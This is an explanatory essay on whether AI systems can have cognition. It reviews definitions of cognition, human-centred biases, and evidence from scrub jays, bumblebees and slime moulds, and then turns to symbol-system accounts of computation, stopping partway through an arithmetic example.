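# Whether AI systems have cognitive capacities: the cognition thesis and the problem of human-centred definitions

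## The cognition thesis and the terms used to debate it

Cognition is the general name for capacities such as learning, memory, reasoning and decision-making. Psychologists have studied these capacities mainly in people and other animals, and some biologists now look for them in plants and single cells. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do many things that people do by thinking, but researchers disagree about whether any of these systems has cognitive capacities. The disagreement is partly about the machines and arguably more about what "cognition" means, because the word has no settled definition and most proposed definitions started from the human case.

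The cognition thesis is the claim that "cognition can emerge from many structurally distinct systems, if they are arranged appropriately" (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025, *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*). Researchers have long looked for human-like capacities in other creatures, stretching the definition of cognition as they went. Voudouris and colleagues see this practice as an endorsement of the thesis, which they do not present as a discovery. They leave it to cognitive science to find out what the right arrangement is.

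They mention three definitions of cognition without choosing one: computations over representations (rule-governed operations on internal states that stand for things), information processing (taking in, storing and using states that correlate with something else), and an emergent property of a complex system (one that appears when many parts interact and that none of the parts has alone). They add that most researchers, whichever definition they prefer, agree that cognition involves mechanisms like learning and memory that produce flexible, adaptive behaviour.

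### What the wording leaves open

Systems could be "structurally distinct" in several ways. An octopus's nervous system is laid out very differently from a human's, with about 60 per cent of its neurons in the arms, yet hardly anyone who studies animal behaviour would deny that both animals have cognition. The thesis is more controversial if it covers organisms without neurons, and still more so if it covers things that are not alive. Systems can also differ in procedure. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines Martians who behave just as we do but have different underlying psychological mechanisms. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent, but also that some internal processes would disqualify a system however well it behaved.

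The thesis depends even more on what "arranged appropriately" means. It could refer to a set of internal representations, a flow of information, or a body that produces and maintains itself. Someone who holds that only living things have cognition can accept the thesis word for word, since bacteria, oak trees and whales are surely distinct enough in structure. So unless the appropriate arrangement is specified, the thesis implies nothing about computers.

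It is also unclear whether cognition comes in degrees. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) describe two camps in *Cognition spaces*. The first holds that a cell following a chemical trail differs from a person reasoning in degree and organisation. The second holds that cognition requires some specific feature, such as a nervous system or the ability to manipulate symbols, and warns that a looser definition would include anything that organises itself or responds to its surroundings. Solé and colleagues side with the first camp and treat cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act upon information.

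*Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz), a later version of the 2025 paper published in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, makes the thesis slightly less clear. It drops the list of three definitions and keeps the original wording of the thesis, but near the end it restates the thesis as a claim about AI in particular, that such systems may have some basic cognitive capacities in common with people and animals. The two claims differ because the original could be true even if no AI system ever had the right arrangement. A machine might also have a kind of cognition that no animal shares, which would support the original claim but not the restatement. "Cognition thesis" here means the original, broader claim.

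### Anthropocentrism and anthropomorphism

Humans are the model case of a cognitive system, which makes it hard to define cognitive systems in general. People think with neurons, in bodies, after a long childhood, and often in words. One example cannot show which of these features matter to cognition and which are incidental. Somebody who had seen only birds might define wings as feathered, and would then have to conclude that bats and insects have no wings.

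Anthropocentrism, in this debate, means treating human cognition as the standard for all cognition without justifying that standard. Comparison with humans is not itself a mistake. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, accept that research on machines has to begin from human capacities, but they want those capacities to serve as a template for the search and not as necessary conditions. The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues similarly in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* that we may learn what minds are from our own case, but that this does not make us the standard for correct attributions. Millière and Rathkopf also show how a definition can settle the question too early. If the definition of a capacity mentions the physical material that carries it out, a silicon computer lacks that capacity by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

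The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2013) distinguishes three forms of the bias in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*. Methodological anthropocentrism is a bias in choosing tests, such as giving animals tasks at which humans happen to excel. Evaluative anthropocentrism is the tendency to find animals interesting or valuable only when they behave like us. Semantic anthropocentrism, the form that most threatens the cognition thesis, means making a vague psychological term precise by setting its standard at the human level.

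Buckner's main example is theory of mind, the capacity to attribute mental states to others. Both sides of the dispute about chimpanzees agree that the animals respond appropriately to what other chimpanzees can see when they compete, but mostly fail to do so when they need to cooperate. Humans also track each other's mental states imperfectly, so whether chimpanzees have theory of mind depends on how reliable the tracking must be, and across how many situations. Buckner objects that the sceptics set the standard at the upper end of human performance and then report that chimpanzees fall below it. More experiments alone cannot settle such a dispute, because the two sides use the term differently.

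Anthropomorphism means ascribing human qualities to a system without sufficient evidence. People do this very readily. In a 1944 study by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, almost all viewers of a film of three moving shapes described them as fighting, chasing or otherwise acting like people. AI systems provide stronger cues, which according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) include fluent language, an emotional tone and a pair of eyes. The paper adds that experts also slip into describing a system in words that assume it has the understanding in dispute.

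Anthropomorphism tends to produce false positives and anthropocentrism false negatives, so the two biases are commonly paired as opposites. But a person can commit both at once, because anthropomorphism is a failure of evidence and anthropocentrism is a failure to justify a standard. Suppose an examiner gives a chatbot a test designed for people and concludes from a high mark that it reasons as people do. The examiner has adopted a human standard without argument and drawn a conclusion from too little evidence. Voudouris and colleagues warn that human-centred tests can lead researchers to credit a machine with too much as well as too little. Resisting one bias also does not protect against the other. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that anthropocentrism among machine-learning researchers comes largely from a reasonable wish to restrain anthropomorphism.

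### Eleven answers to one question

Definitions of cognition differ widely, as a symposium published in *Current Biology* in July 2019 shows. Geoffrey North, who introduced it, invited eleven researchers to explain what they understood by the word, and *What is cognition?* (Bayne, Brainard and colleagues, 2019) collects their answers. North's examples of the difficulty included rooks, which will drop stones into a container of water until a floating worm rises within reach. This raises the question of whether the birds know something about displacement. Another question is whether an organism without a nervous system, such as a plant, can have cognition at all.

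The answers differ. The philosopher Tim Bayne ties cognition to the use of concepts, the psychologist Richard Byrne to the handling of information in general, and Barbara Webb, of Edinburgh's School of Informatics, to the ability to use a model. They disagree even about simple cases, such as an animal that learns to associate an odour with a shock and then avoids it. Thomas Suddendorf counts associative learning as a form of cognition, but Webb does not count a simple association of this sort. Lars Chittka complains that the broadest definitions help scholars make fashionable claims about intelligence. Bence Ölveczky, who had spent a month asking colleagues what they meant by the term, attributes its survival partly to historical inertia and "human chauvinism", and suggests that neuroscientists consider giving it up. Eleven invited contributors are not a survey of the field, and North's questions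 were about organisms, not machines. Still, if specialists disagree about whether a conditioned aversion is cognitive, we should not expect them to agree about a computer program.

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, sorts these positions into two groups. Cognition "liberals" call a process cognitive when it handles information adaptively and scientists can usefully model it as computation. "Conservatives" call a process cognitive only when it shares something fundamental with the kinds of human thought that people prize. It must involve reasoning and operate on beliefs, desires and propositions, which are sentence-like mental representations. It is also typically available to conscious awareness.

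Heyes favours the liberal sense but regards both as legitimate. The conservative sense has a long history in Western thought, but it implies that much of what cognitive scientists now study, such as swarms of bees and shoals of fish, has nothing to do with cognition. The liberal sense fits current practice but is vague, because it relies on words like "information" and "computation" that themselves need defining. Heyes argues that the real trouble starts when people treat evidence for cognition in one sense as evidence for it in the other. The rooks certainly have cognition in the liberal sense, but in the conservative sense they are no better candidates than rats that press levers for food, because learning from reward could explain the behaviour of both.

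The conservative sense openly takes human thought as its model, but that alone does not make it anthropocentric. Reasoning with beliefs may mark a real division between kinds of system, and conservatives can justify their standard if they can argue for that division without appealing to the fact that humans have this capacity. Whether anyone has done so is a separate question.

Cognition needs to be distinguished from intelligence and consciousness. In ordinary use, "intelligence" refers to how well a system performs, whereas a system can have a cognitive capacity such as memory and perform poorly. Some philosophers, including Block, also use "intelligent" for having thought or reason at all, which is close to Heyes's conservative sense of cognition. Consciousness, in its most disputed sense, is experience, which Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, describes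 as what it is like to be in a state. Byrne's definition of cognition covers both conscious and unconscious information processing, and most liberals could say the same of theirs. Conservatives link cognition to awareness, so they separate it less clearly from consciousness, but one can still ask whether a system reasons without first settling whether it feels anything.

### How a language model works

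A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units whose connections each have a numerical weight. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that developers first pretrain the network on an enormous body of text and code, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes a probability for each possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The pretrained model can continue a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers train it further on sample conversations and people's rankings of its replies. They also train the most advanced models to produce a reasoning trace, a written series of intermediate steps, before answering. When run, the model repeatedly produces a likely next token and adds it to its input. To make an agent, engineers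 connect the model to external tools, databases and often a memory store. For instance, the model might generate a command to search a file; the surrounding software runs the command and returns the result as text for the model to process.

### Four test cases

Later sections apply each account of cognition to the same four cases. Few defenders of these accounts have given a verdict on all four. The missing verdicts are inferred from their definitions and marked as inferences.

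In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) describes a thermostat that turns the heating off when a room is one degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is one degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He grants that people can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, and that the device need not understand the concept "too cold". He still calls the ascription legitimate, partly to provoke people who think such talk sloppy. One advantage of the ascription is that the same small set of beliefs fits all thermostats, even though they measure temperature by various mechanisms.

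An imagined **lookup-table machine** converses by copying lines from a list of every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. McCarthy raised the idea in passing in 1956, and Block worked it out in detail in 1981; philosophers often call the machine Blockhead. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one and types out its next line. After the person replies, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far. Its answers would be as sensible as those of the people who compiled the list, even though it only searches and copies. Nobody could build it, because even with only a thousand sensible continuations at each of twenty turns, the list would need 10<sup>60</sup> entries.

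The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell with no neurons. It spreads out as a network of tubes, and its contractions drive fluid through them. When placed in a maze with food at separate points, it comes to connect the food by short, well-connected paths. Solé and colleagues model the network as settling towards the lowest transport cost, defined as ½ Σ (L/D)Q² over all the tubes, where L is a tube's length, D its conductivity and Q the flow through it. Heavy flow through a long or narrow tube adds a lot to this sum, and reinforcing a tube reduces the sum by raising D. The same mathematics describes current in a network of electrical resistors. Solé and colleagues deny that the mould computes the solution internally in any representational sense. They attribute the path to the mould's growth together with the walls that the experimenter built, and call this combination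 hybrid cognition.

The **language-model agent** in this example is a model with the training described above that can produce reasoning traces and is connected to a file system and a program that runs code. When a user asks it to find out why a piece of software crashes, it retrieves files, generates text that names a possible cause, runs a test, takes in the output and generates a different cause if the test fails. Its conversation may be as fluent as Blockhead's, but it is not literally a lookup table. Millière and Buckner point to evidence that language models produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount of that data. The agent's goals come mostly from designers and users. It is not alive, and unlike the slime mould it does nothing to build or repair the material it runs on.

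## How cognition came to be attributed to animals, plants and single cells

According to Voudouris and colleagues, researchers first looked for cognition in vertebrates such as primates, birds, dolphins and whales, later in invertebrates such as bees and octopuses, and most recently in bacteria, plants and slime moulds. Slime moulds became candidates only around the year 2000. The evidence is much better for some of these groups than for others.

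### Animal machines and Darwin's reply

For most of Western history, philosophers denied that animals reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* traces this view from Aristotle, who defined the human being as the rational animal, through Thomas Aquinas, who thought animals irrational because they are not free, to René Descartes. Descartes held that animals are automata, bodies that run by mechanism alone. He argued that animals never put words or other signs together to express thoughts, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* calls the language-test argument. He also argued that animals do a few things better than we do but fail at so many others that their skill must come from the arrangement of their organs, not from a general power of reason. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he also offered both arguments as tests for telling a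 human being from a machine built to look like one.

Charles Darwin's theory of evolution made such a sharp division hard to defend. If humans descend from other animals, we should expect human mental capacities to have precursors. In the symposium by Bayne and colleagues, Bence Ölveczky quotes Darwin's view that the difference between human and animal minds is "one of degree and not of kind". Common descent is a reason to look for these precursors, but it doesn't establish which animals have which capacities. For evidence of that, Darwin's early followers relied heavily on anecdotes about clever pets.

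### Morgan's canon and the return of cognitive terms

The best-known response to the anecdotes came from the British philosopher-psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan (1852–1936). Fitzpatrick and Goodrich note in *Building a science of animal minds* that textbooks usually call him the father of modern comparative psychology. Morgan's canon, published in 1894, is the rule that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Morgan's fox terrier could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched the dog discover this by accident and improve with repetition, though a visitor might have thought it understood latches. A few years later, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when they pulled a loop or pressed a lever. Their escape times fell gradually over many trials, which looked more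 like trial and error than sudden understanding.

Behaviourists, who dominated American psychology for much of the early twentieth century, went further and confined the science to observable behaviour. They studied which stimuli and rewards change what a rat does, and avoided asking what the rat remembers or expects. Mental vocabulary returned first in the study of people. Richard Byrne, another contributor to the symposium, dates the change to the 1950s, when psychologists began to describe the mind as a processor of information. Biologists adopted this approach later. Byrne says a cognitive researcher asks what an animal notices, remembers and can compute with, whereas a learning theorist tries to explain its behaviour without any representations of knowledge in its brain. His example of the cognitive approach is research on bird navigation, in which biologists ask whether birds have the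 mental equivalent of a compass or a map.

Byrne also warns that people often misuse Morgan's kind of caution by treating "cognition" and "learning" as rival explanations and looking for a decisive experiment. Byrne considers them different ways of studying behaviour, so no experiment could decide between them. Morgan's canon is still useful if read more narrowly, as a demand to test a simple explanation before accepting a complicated one.

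### What scrub jays remember

Psychologists had generally thought that only people have episodic memory, which is memory of particular events, including what happened, where and when. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested whether scrub jays, which hide food and dig it up later, remember what they hid, where and when.

Each bird hid peanuts in one side of a sand-filled tray and wax-moth larvae in the other. It hid the two foods 120 hours apart and could search the tray four hours after the second session, so the larvae, which jays prefer, had been in the sand for either 4 or 124 hours. Some of the birds had learned in earlier trials that larvae rot over the longer interval. For the test, the experimenters removed all the food and replaced the sand so that the birds could not search by sight or smell. Of the birds that had learned that larvae rot, 80 per cent searched the larva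 side first when they had hidden the larvae 4 hours earlier, and all of them searched the peanut side first when they had hidden the larvae 124 hours earlier.

The jays cannot have switched just because they forgot larvae faster than peanuts. Clayton and Dickinson also tested birds for which they had always swapped the old larvae for fresh ones during training, and these birds all went to the larva side first after both intervals. The numbers were small. Eight birds began in each of these two groups, and a few were left out of the analysis because they did not hide both foods. However, *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* reports a later study that replicated the findings and addressed other possible explanations. Clayton and Dickinson called the memory "episodic-like" because people who remember an event also feel that they are reliving it, and a jay's behaviour cannot show whether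 it has that experience.

Birds have no mammalian neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that supports much of human thought, so the jays are good evidence that differently built brains can support similar kinds of memory. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues, 2020) lists several bird species that match non-human primates in tasks on causal reasoning and delayed gratification. It also cites evidence that cichlid fish can infer that A ranks above C after learning that A ranks above B and B above C.

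Studying a wider range of animals has not automatically removed anthropocentrism from the field. Bräuer and colleagues complain that it still takes human skills as its standard. For instance, many experimenters have tested whether animals can find hidden food by following where a human points. Apes mostly fail unless they have lived closely with people, which is unsurprising because apes compete for food and would have little reason to expect anyone to tell them where it is.

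### Bumblebees

Insects are a harder case than birds, because their brains are tiny and much of their behaviour looks automatic. In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017) rewarded bumblebees with sugar solution for moving a ball to a target. Some bees first watched a trained bee or a model bee do it, some watched a hidden magnet move the ball, and some had no demonstration. Bees that had watched a live or model demonstrator learned the task most efficiently. The demonstrators had moved balls over long distances, but the observers used the ball nearest the target, even when it was a different colour from the one they had seen moved.

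The movement itself may not have been new to the bees. Dave Goulson, a bumblebee researcher quoted in Science News' *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal*, pointed out that bees drag nesting material while walking backwards, much as they moved the balls. But this does not explain why the observer bees switched to a nearer ball. They had evidently learned something about the result to achieve, not just a sequence of movements. It is less clear whether they compared the distances or just took the first ball they met near the target.

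A later experiment shows more clearly what bees can and cannot learn alone. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push a red tab and uncover sugar solution. Two colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day over 12 days, and a third colony for 24 days, but no bee opened one. The demonstrators took about two days to train, and the experimenters had to put a temporary reward under the blue tab to get them started. Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside demonstrators for 30 to 40 sessions, and five learned to open the box although they had never received a reward for the first step.

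All five successful bees had been paired with demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in a single movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators made two separate pushes succeeded, which suggests that combining the steps into one movement made them much easier to learn. Only two of the successful bees went on to open ten or more boxes. The experiment is strong evidence that bees learn from each other, but weaker evidence that they understand how the box works.

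*Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, an earlier study of bumblebees, came to a similar conclusion. Some bees learned to pull a string to get food, and a few worked out how to do it without training, but the study attributes their success to association and perceptual feedback rather than an understanding of how the string connects to the food. It adds that most vertebrates that solve such tasks also seem to rely on feedback. A sceptic who discounts the bees' success for this reason should therefore apply the same standard to animals with larger brains.

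### How a slime mould finds the shortest path

*Intelligence* (2000), a short article in *Nature* by Toshiyuki Nakagaki, Hiroyasu Yamada and Ágota Tóth, reported that *Physarum* can solve a maze without a brain. The mould first fills the whole maze. When there is food at two points, the tubes in the dead ends disappear first. The longer of the remaining routes then tend to wither, until one tube joins the two pieces of food.

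Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007), in *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding*, explain this by feedback between the flow through a tube and the tube's width. The mould contracts about every two minutes, pushing fluid back and forth through its tubes. Tubes with a lot of flow widen, probably because the moving fluid stretches and aligns the protein fibres in their walls. A wider tube offers less resistance, so it carries more fluid and widens further. Tubes with little flow shrink.

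In the model, the flow Q through a tube equals D/L times the difference in pressure between its ends, where L is again the tube's length and D its conductivity, which rises steeply with width. The conductivity then changes at the rate

dD/dt = f(Q) − D.

The term f(Q) is growth caused by flow, and −D is decay. With no flow, D falls towards zero. The simplest growth rule is f(Q) = Q.

Suppose two tubes join the same two pieces of food, one of length 1 and the other of length 2, and the total flow is always 1. Both tubes have the same pressure difference, so they share the flow in proportion to conductivity divided by length (D/L). If both start with a conductivity of 0.5, the short tube gets 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67 of the flow and the long one gets 0.33. If time advances in steps of half a unit, each tube's new conductivity is the average of its old conductivity and its flow. The short tube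 rises to (0.5 + 0.67)/2 = 0.58 and the long one falls to (0.5 + 0.33)/2 = 0.42. At the next step the short tube gets a larger share of the flow, because it is now wider as well as shorter.

| Step | Conductivity, short tube | Conductivity, long tube | Flow, short tube | Flow, long tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
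| 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Nothing in this process measures the two lengths or compares them. The long tube starves because the fluid meets more resistance there.

The outcome depends on the growth rule. Tero and colleagues also tried f(Q) = Q<sup>μ</sup> with different values of the exponent μ. When μ is 1, as in the table, only the shorter tube remains, whatever the starting widths. When μ is 2, one tube takes over sooner, but it can be the longer one. A tube twice as long will take over if it starts out more than four times as conductive. When μ is below 1, both tubes remain. The available measurements of real tubes were too rough to determine the rule. Tero and colleagues thought an S-shaped growth curve more realistic, since tubes have a maximum width, and with that curve several routes can remain if the flow is heavy. Real moulds do keep more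 routes when food is scarce, so the organism does more than find shortest paths.

Tero and colleagues describe the process as information processing without a nervous system, and stress that it needs no central processor. Solé and colleagues deny that the mould represents the solution internally, which is compatible with this description. But most researchers expect cognition to include learning or memory, and the maze result is only weak evidence of either. The widths of the tubes preserve a trace of past flow, but a riverbed does too, so such a trace is not enough to show memory.

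### Habituation without neurons

Better evidence comes from habituation, in which the response to a repeated stimulus declines. It is arguably the simplest form of learning. Experimenters need to distinguish it from tiredness and from a loss of sensory sensitivity.

In *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) made slime moulds cross a bridge of agar jelly once a day to reach food. For some moulds, the bridge contained quinine, a bitter substance that slime moulds avoid. These moulds crossed slowly at first and faster as the days went on. After two days of plain bridges, they were again reluctant to cross quinine. The experiment was large for the field, with 68, 82 and 100 moulds in its three groups. The review *Thoughts from the forest floor* explains that moulds used to quinine still hesitated at caffeine, and those used to caffeine still hesitated at quinine,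 which rules out tiredness and a general loss of sensitivity. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* (2023) reports that a second laboratory confirmed the quinine result after four days of training.

Habituation can pass from one slime mould to another. In Quanta Magazine's *Slime Molds Remember — but Do They Learn?*, Audrey Dussutour described how her team cut slime moulds into more than 4,000 pieces, trained half of the pieces to tolerate salt, and let pieces fuse in various combinations. A fused mould that contained one trained piece behaved as if the whole had been trained.

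This is impressive, but it may have a simple chemical explanation. The moulds absorb and retain the substances they cross, and further experiments indicate that this retention is closely involved in the habituation, so fusion might do little more than transfer a chemical. One could object that alcohol retained in the body also changes a drinker's behaviour, and we do not call that learning. But animal memories are also physical changes in cells, so a chemical basis does not rule out memory. The case for memory depends on the retained substance serving as a record that adjusts the mould's later behaviour to what it has met before. The effect is specific and reversible, which fits that description but does not prove it. The 2023 study suggests that the layout of the tube network also matters.

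The most recent model has a still simpler mechanism. Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, treat the mould as a front and a rear, each with its own fluid pressure. The tip advances at a speed proportional to the rear pressure minus the front pressure. Quinine changes the chemistry at the front directly, and the effect reaches the rear by diffusion. The pressures at the end of one day carry over to the next, and the model has no other memory. With its best settings, it reproduced the faster crossings, the recovery after plain bridges and the normal speed on plain bridges, with a typical error of about 0.9 hours. However, the model was designed to explain only two of the ten hallmarks of habituation that biologists recognise (the declining response and the recovery). A good fit also cannot show that real moulds work this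 way.

### Other cells, and plants

Other brainless organisms besides *Physarum* also habituate. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond dweller, contracts when disturbed, but contracts less if the disturbance continues. The leaves of the sensitive plant, *Mimosa*, close when touched, but eventually stay open if the touching continues. *Habituation as optimal filtering* (2024) offers a reason why such different organisms would share this ability. A contracted *Stentor* cannot feed and a closed leaf captures less light, so both organisms benefit from ignoring disturbances that turn out to be harmless, such as rain.

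Associative learning, in which an organism links one stimulus with another as Pavlov's dogs did, is a stronger claim, and the evidence for it is more disputed. In the mid-twentieth century, Beatrice Gelber reported conditioning the single-celled *Paramecium*. Other scientists contested this, but *Bioluminescence and Photoreception in Unicellular Organisms* describes Gelber's work as recently rehabilitated. De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) reported conditioned behaviour in amoebae.

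The most famous claim about plants, that pea seedlings can learn by association, has less support. Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported it in 2016. They trained seedlings in Y-shaped mazes for three days, with a fan blowing before a light came on in either the same arm or the opposite one. When the seedlings later had to grow into one arm or the other, the fan alone influenced the direction of trained plants but not untrained ones. Kasey Markel repeated the procedure in 2020 with more plants and a fully blinded analysis, and did not find the effect. Unless someone else reproduces the original result, it should not count as evidence that plants form associations. Markel's result does not affect the evidence for habituation in *Mimosa*, which is a much simpler form of learning.

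Some researchers now study all these organisms in one programme called basal cognition. *Reframing cognition* (2021) introduces it with a "toolkit" of capacities, including perception, memory, learning, decision making and communication, that scientists can look for separately in anything from a bacterium to a person. Separating them is sensible because a failure to find associative learning in peas has no bearing on whether slime moulds have memory. Researchers have also begun to design these capacities. In 2026 *Engineering Basal Cognition* described minimal genetic circuits for habituation, for its opposite, sensitisation, and for responding differently to spaced training than to the same training crammed together.

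### Chittka's objection

Lars Chittka thinks the term "cognition" is now applied too widely. Chittka co-authored all three bumblebee studies, so the objection is unlikely to come from a wish to reserve cognition for humans. Chittka objects that some scholars apply the term to any clever biological solution, whether it comes from mental processes or hardwired responses. Speaking of cognition in plants, or of "distributed cognition" in ant colonies, suggests something like thinking, when the evidence shows only some form of information processing.

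Chittka would reserve the word "cognition" for what he calls offline processing, which goes beyond tracking what the senses are receiving. An animal does this when it combines information from separate events into something new, or when it recognises by touch a shape it has only seen. Success at a task is not enough to show offline processing, because there may be an easy way to do the task. Some insects pass counting tests by inspecting the items one after another, and Vasas and Chittka found that an artificial network of just four neurons can estimate number in the same way.

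On this standard, the slime mould's maze-solving does not qualify, and neither does habituation in any of the organisms above. Scrub jays probably do, because they combine memories of where and how long ago they stored larvae with what they have learned about rotting. Barbara Webb draws a similar line using a different test. She prefers to reserve terms like "decides" for cases such as an animal acting towards a goal it cannot currently perceive, whereas some biologists also say that a bacterium "decides" when a chemical gradient makes it switch from swimming to tumbling.

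The objection's weak point, which Chittka concedes, is that there is no clear boundary between simple learning and cognition. The same neural circuits that support basic association can also learn rules. To address this, Chittka proposes measuring complexity "in neural processing terms", for example by showing that cognitive operations need more processing stages in sequence. Taken literally, this would exclude plants and slime moulds by definition, since they have no neurons. But one could count processing stages in any system, whatever its material, and the proposal would then give a reason for where to draw the line instead of assuming it.

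Chittka is right about the rhetoric, because when a paper demonstrates habituation in a cell, calling it cognition adds nothing to the evidence. The objection is weaker against people who openly use the word in Heyes's liberal sense, to mean the adaptive handling of information, and do not suggest that the cell thinks.

### Why the record stops short of machines

How much this history supports the cognition thesis depends on which of those senses one adopts. In the liberal sense, the thesis is well supported among living things, because a jay, a bumblebee and a slime mould (a giant cell without neurons) all adjust their behaviour to past experience by quite different means. The conservative sense excludes the slime mould and makes the bumblebee a doubtful case, so the remaining variety is mostly among animals with sizeable brains.

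The record is not direct evidence about computers in either sense. Every organism in it feeds, grows, repairs itself and shares ancestors with the others. Darwin expected animals to have something like our capacities because of common descent, a reason that does not apply to machines. Because all the cases are living things, comparing them cannot show whether being alive is part of the appropriate arrangement or just something they have in common.

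Experiments on particular animals showed that sceptics were wrong about birds and then about bees. Such experiments can also fail, as they did with peas, so these earlier cases don't show that sceptics will be wrong about machines. Solé and colleagues make a more relevant point, that small networks of molecules can have memory without being part of any cell. If memory counts as a component of cognition, then at least one component does not need a living body.

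The slime mould raises the issue most clearly. Anyone can run Tero and colleagues' equations on an ordinary computer, and the simulated tubes will select the shorter path as the mould does, although no fluid flows and nothing is fed. If the rule that the mould's tubes follow is enough to make its path-finding cognitive, then the simulation's path-finding is cognitive too. Denying that the simulation is cognitive therefore means that the mould's cognition, if it has any, depends on something besides the rule.

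## Cognition as computation over representations

On the classical account in cognitive science, cognition is computation over representations, whether neurons or transistors carry it out. Following the slime mould's rule therefore counts as cognition, in the mould or in a simulation of it, only if the states that the rule transforms stand for something.

### Physical symbol systems

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, gave the best-known statement of this view in their lecture for the 1975 Turing Award. The published version, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), defines a physical symbol system as a machine that produces a changing collection of symbol structures. Symbols are physical patterns that combine into larger structures called expressions, and the system has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Newell and Simon add that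 these symbols are not limited to the ones humans use.

An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. For example, a file name designates a file because a computer that has the name can open or delete the file. A system interprets an expression when the expression designates one of the system's own processes and the system carries that process out, as a computer does with the command "delete". There are further requirements, including that a symbol can designate any expression and that expressions last until something changes them. A system that meets these requirements closely resembles a general-purpose computer, as Newell and Simon intended.

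Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, when analysed, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any such system, if it is large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence. An ordinary laptop's lack of general intelligence therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, since nobody has organised the laptop in the right way.

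A system capable of general intelligent action can, in any real situation, behave in ways that suit its ends and the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. This is the same scope as human action, so humans set the breadth of the standard, but the definition does not mention brains or bodies. Newell and Simon present the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false. It concerns general intelligence, so it does not cover what a system needs for a single capacity such as memory.

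### The language of thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor added the language of thought hypothesis, according to which we think in mental representations that combine much as words do in a sentence. The thought that John loves Mary has parts that stand for John, Mary and loving, and rearranging those parts gives the thought that Mary loves John. This would explain why people who can think one of these thoughts can normally think the other.

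In 1988 Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this point against artificial neural networks. They argued that a network without such structure could not explain thought, while a network with it would merely be one way of building a symbol system. It is still unclear whether the numbers inside a network count as symbols. According to the encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system*, David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau warned that the "sufficient" half of Newell and Simon's hypothesis becomes trivial if every signal counts as a symbol. On a stricter reading of "symbol", a neural network with general intelligence but no symbols would refute the "necessary" half. It would not refute the broader idea that cognition is computation over representations, because representations do not have to resemble sentences.

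The material is irrelevant on all these versions because a computation is defined by how its states lead to one another. Any material whose states can be related in that way will do, though whether very different materials can share a cognitive capacity is a separate dispute. Rapaport (2026) defends this view in *Has AI Succeeded?*, arguing that AI can fail to reproduce cognition only if some essential aspect of cognition is not computable, and that nobody has produced a generally accepted argument that any aspect is not computable. He leaves conscious experience aside as a possible exception.

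But even if cognition is computable, a computer running the right program does not necessarily have it. The weather may be computable too, but a simulated storm produces no rain. A machine that simulates adding two numbers, however, does add them. The classical account therefore depends on the further claim that cognition is more like addition than like a storm.

### Two ways to add

Suppose a machine has to add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99. It could store every answer in a table with 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries, one for each ordered pair of numbers. Given 47 and 38, the machine looks in row 47, column 38 and finds 85.

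A second machine uses column addition. It stores only the 10 × 10 = 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. Given 47 and 38, it adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1. It then adds 4 and 3 to get 7, and adds the carried 1 to get 8, so the answer is 85. A table for numbers of up to n digits would need 10<sup>2n</sup> entries, which is a million for three digits. The column machine needs the same hundred sums however long the numbers are.

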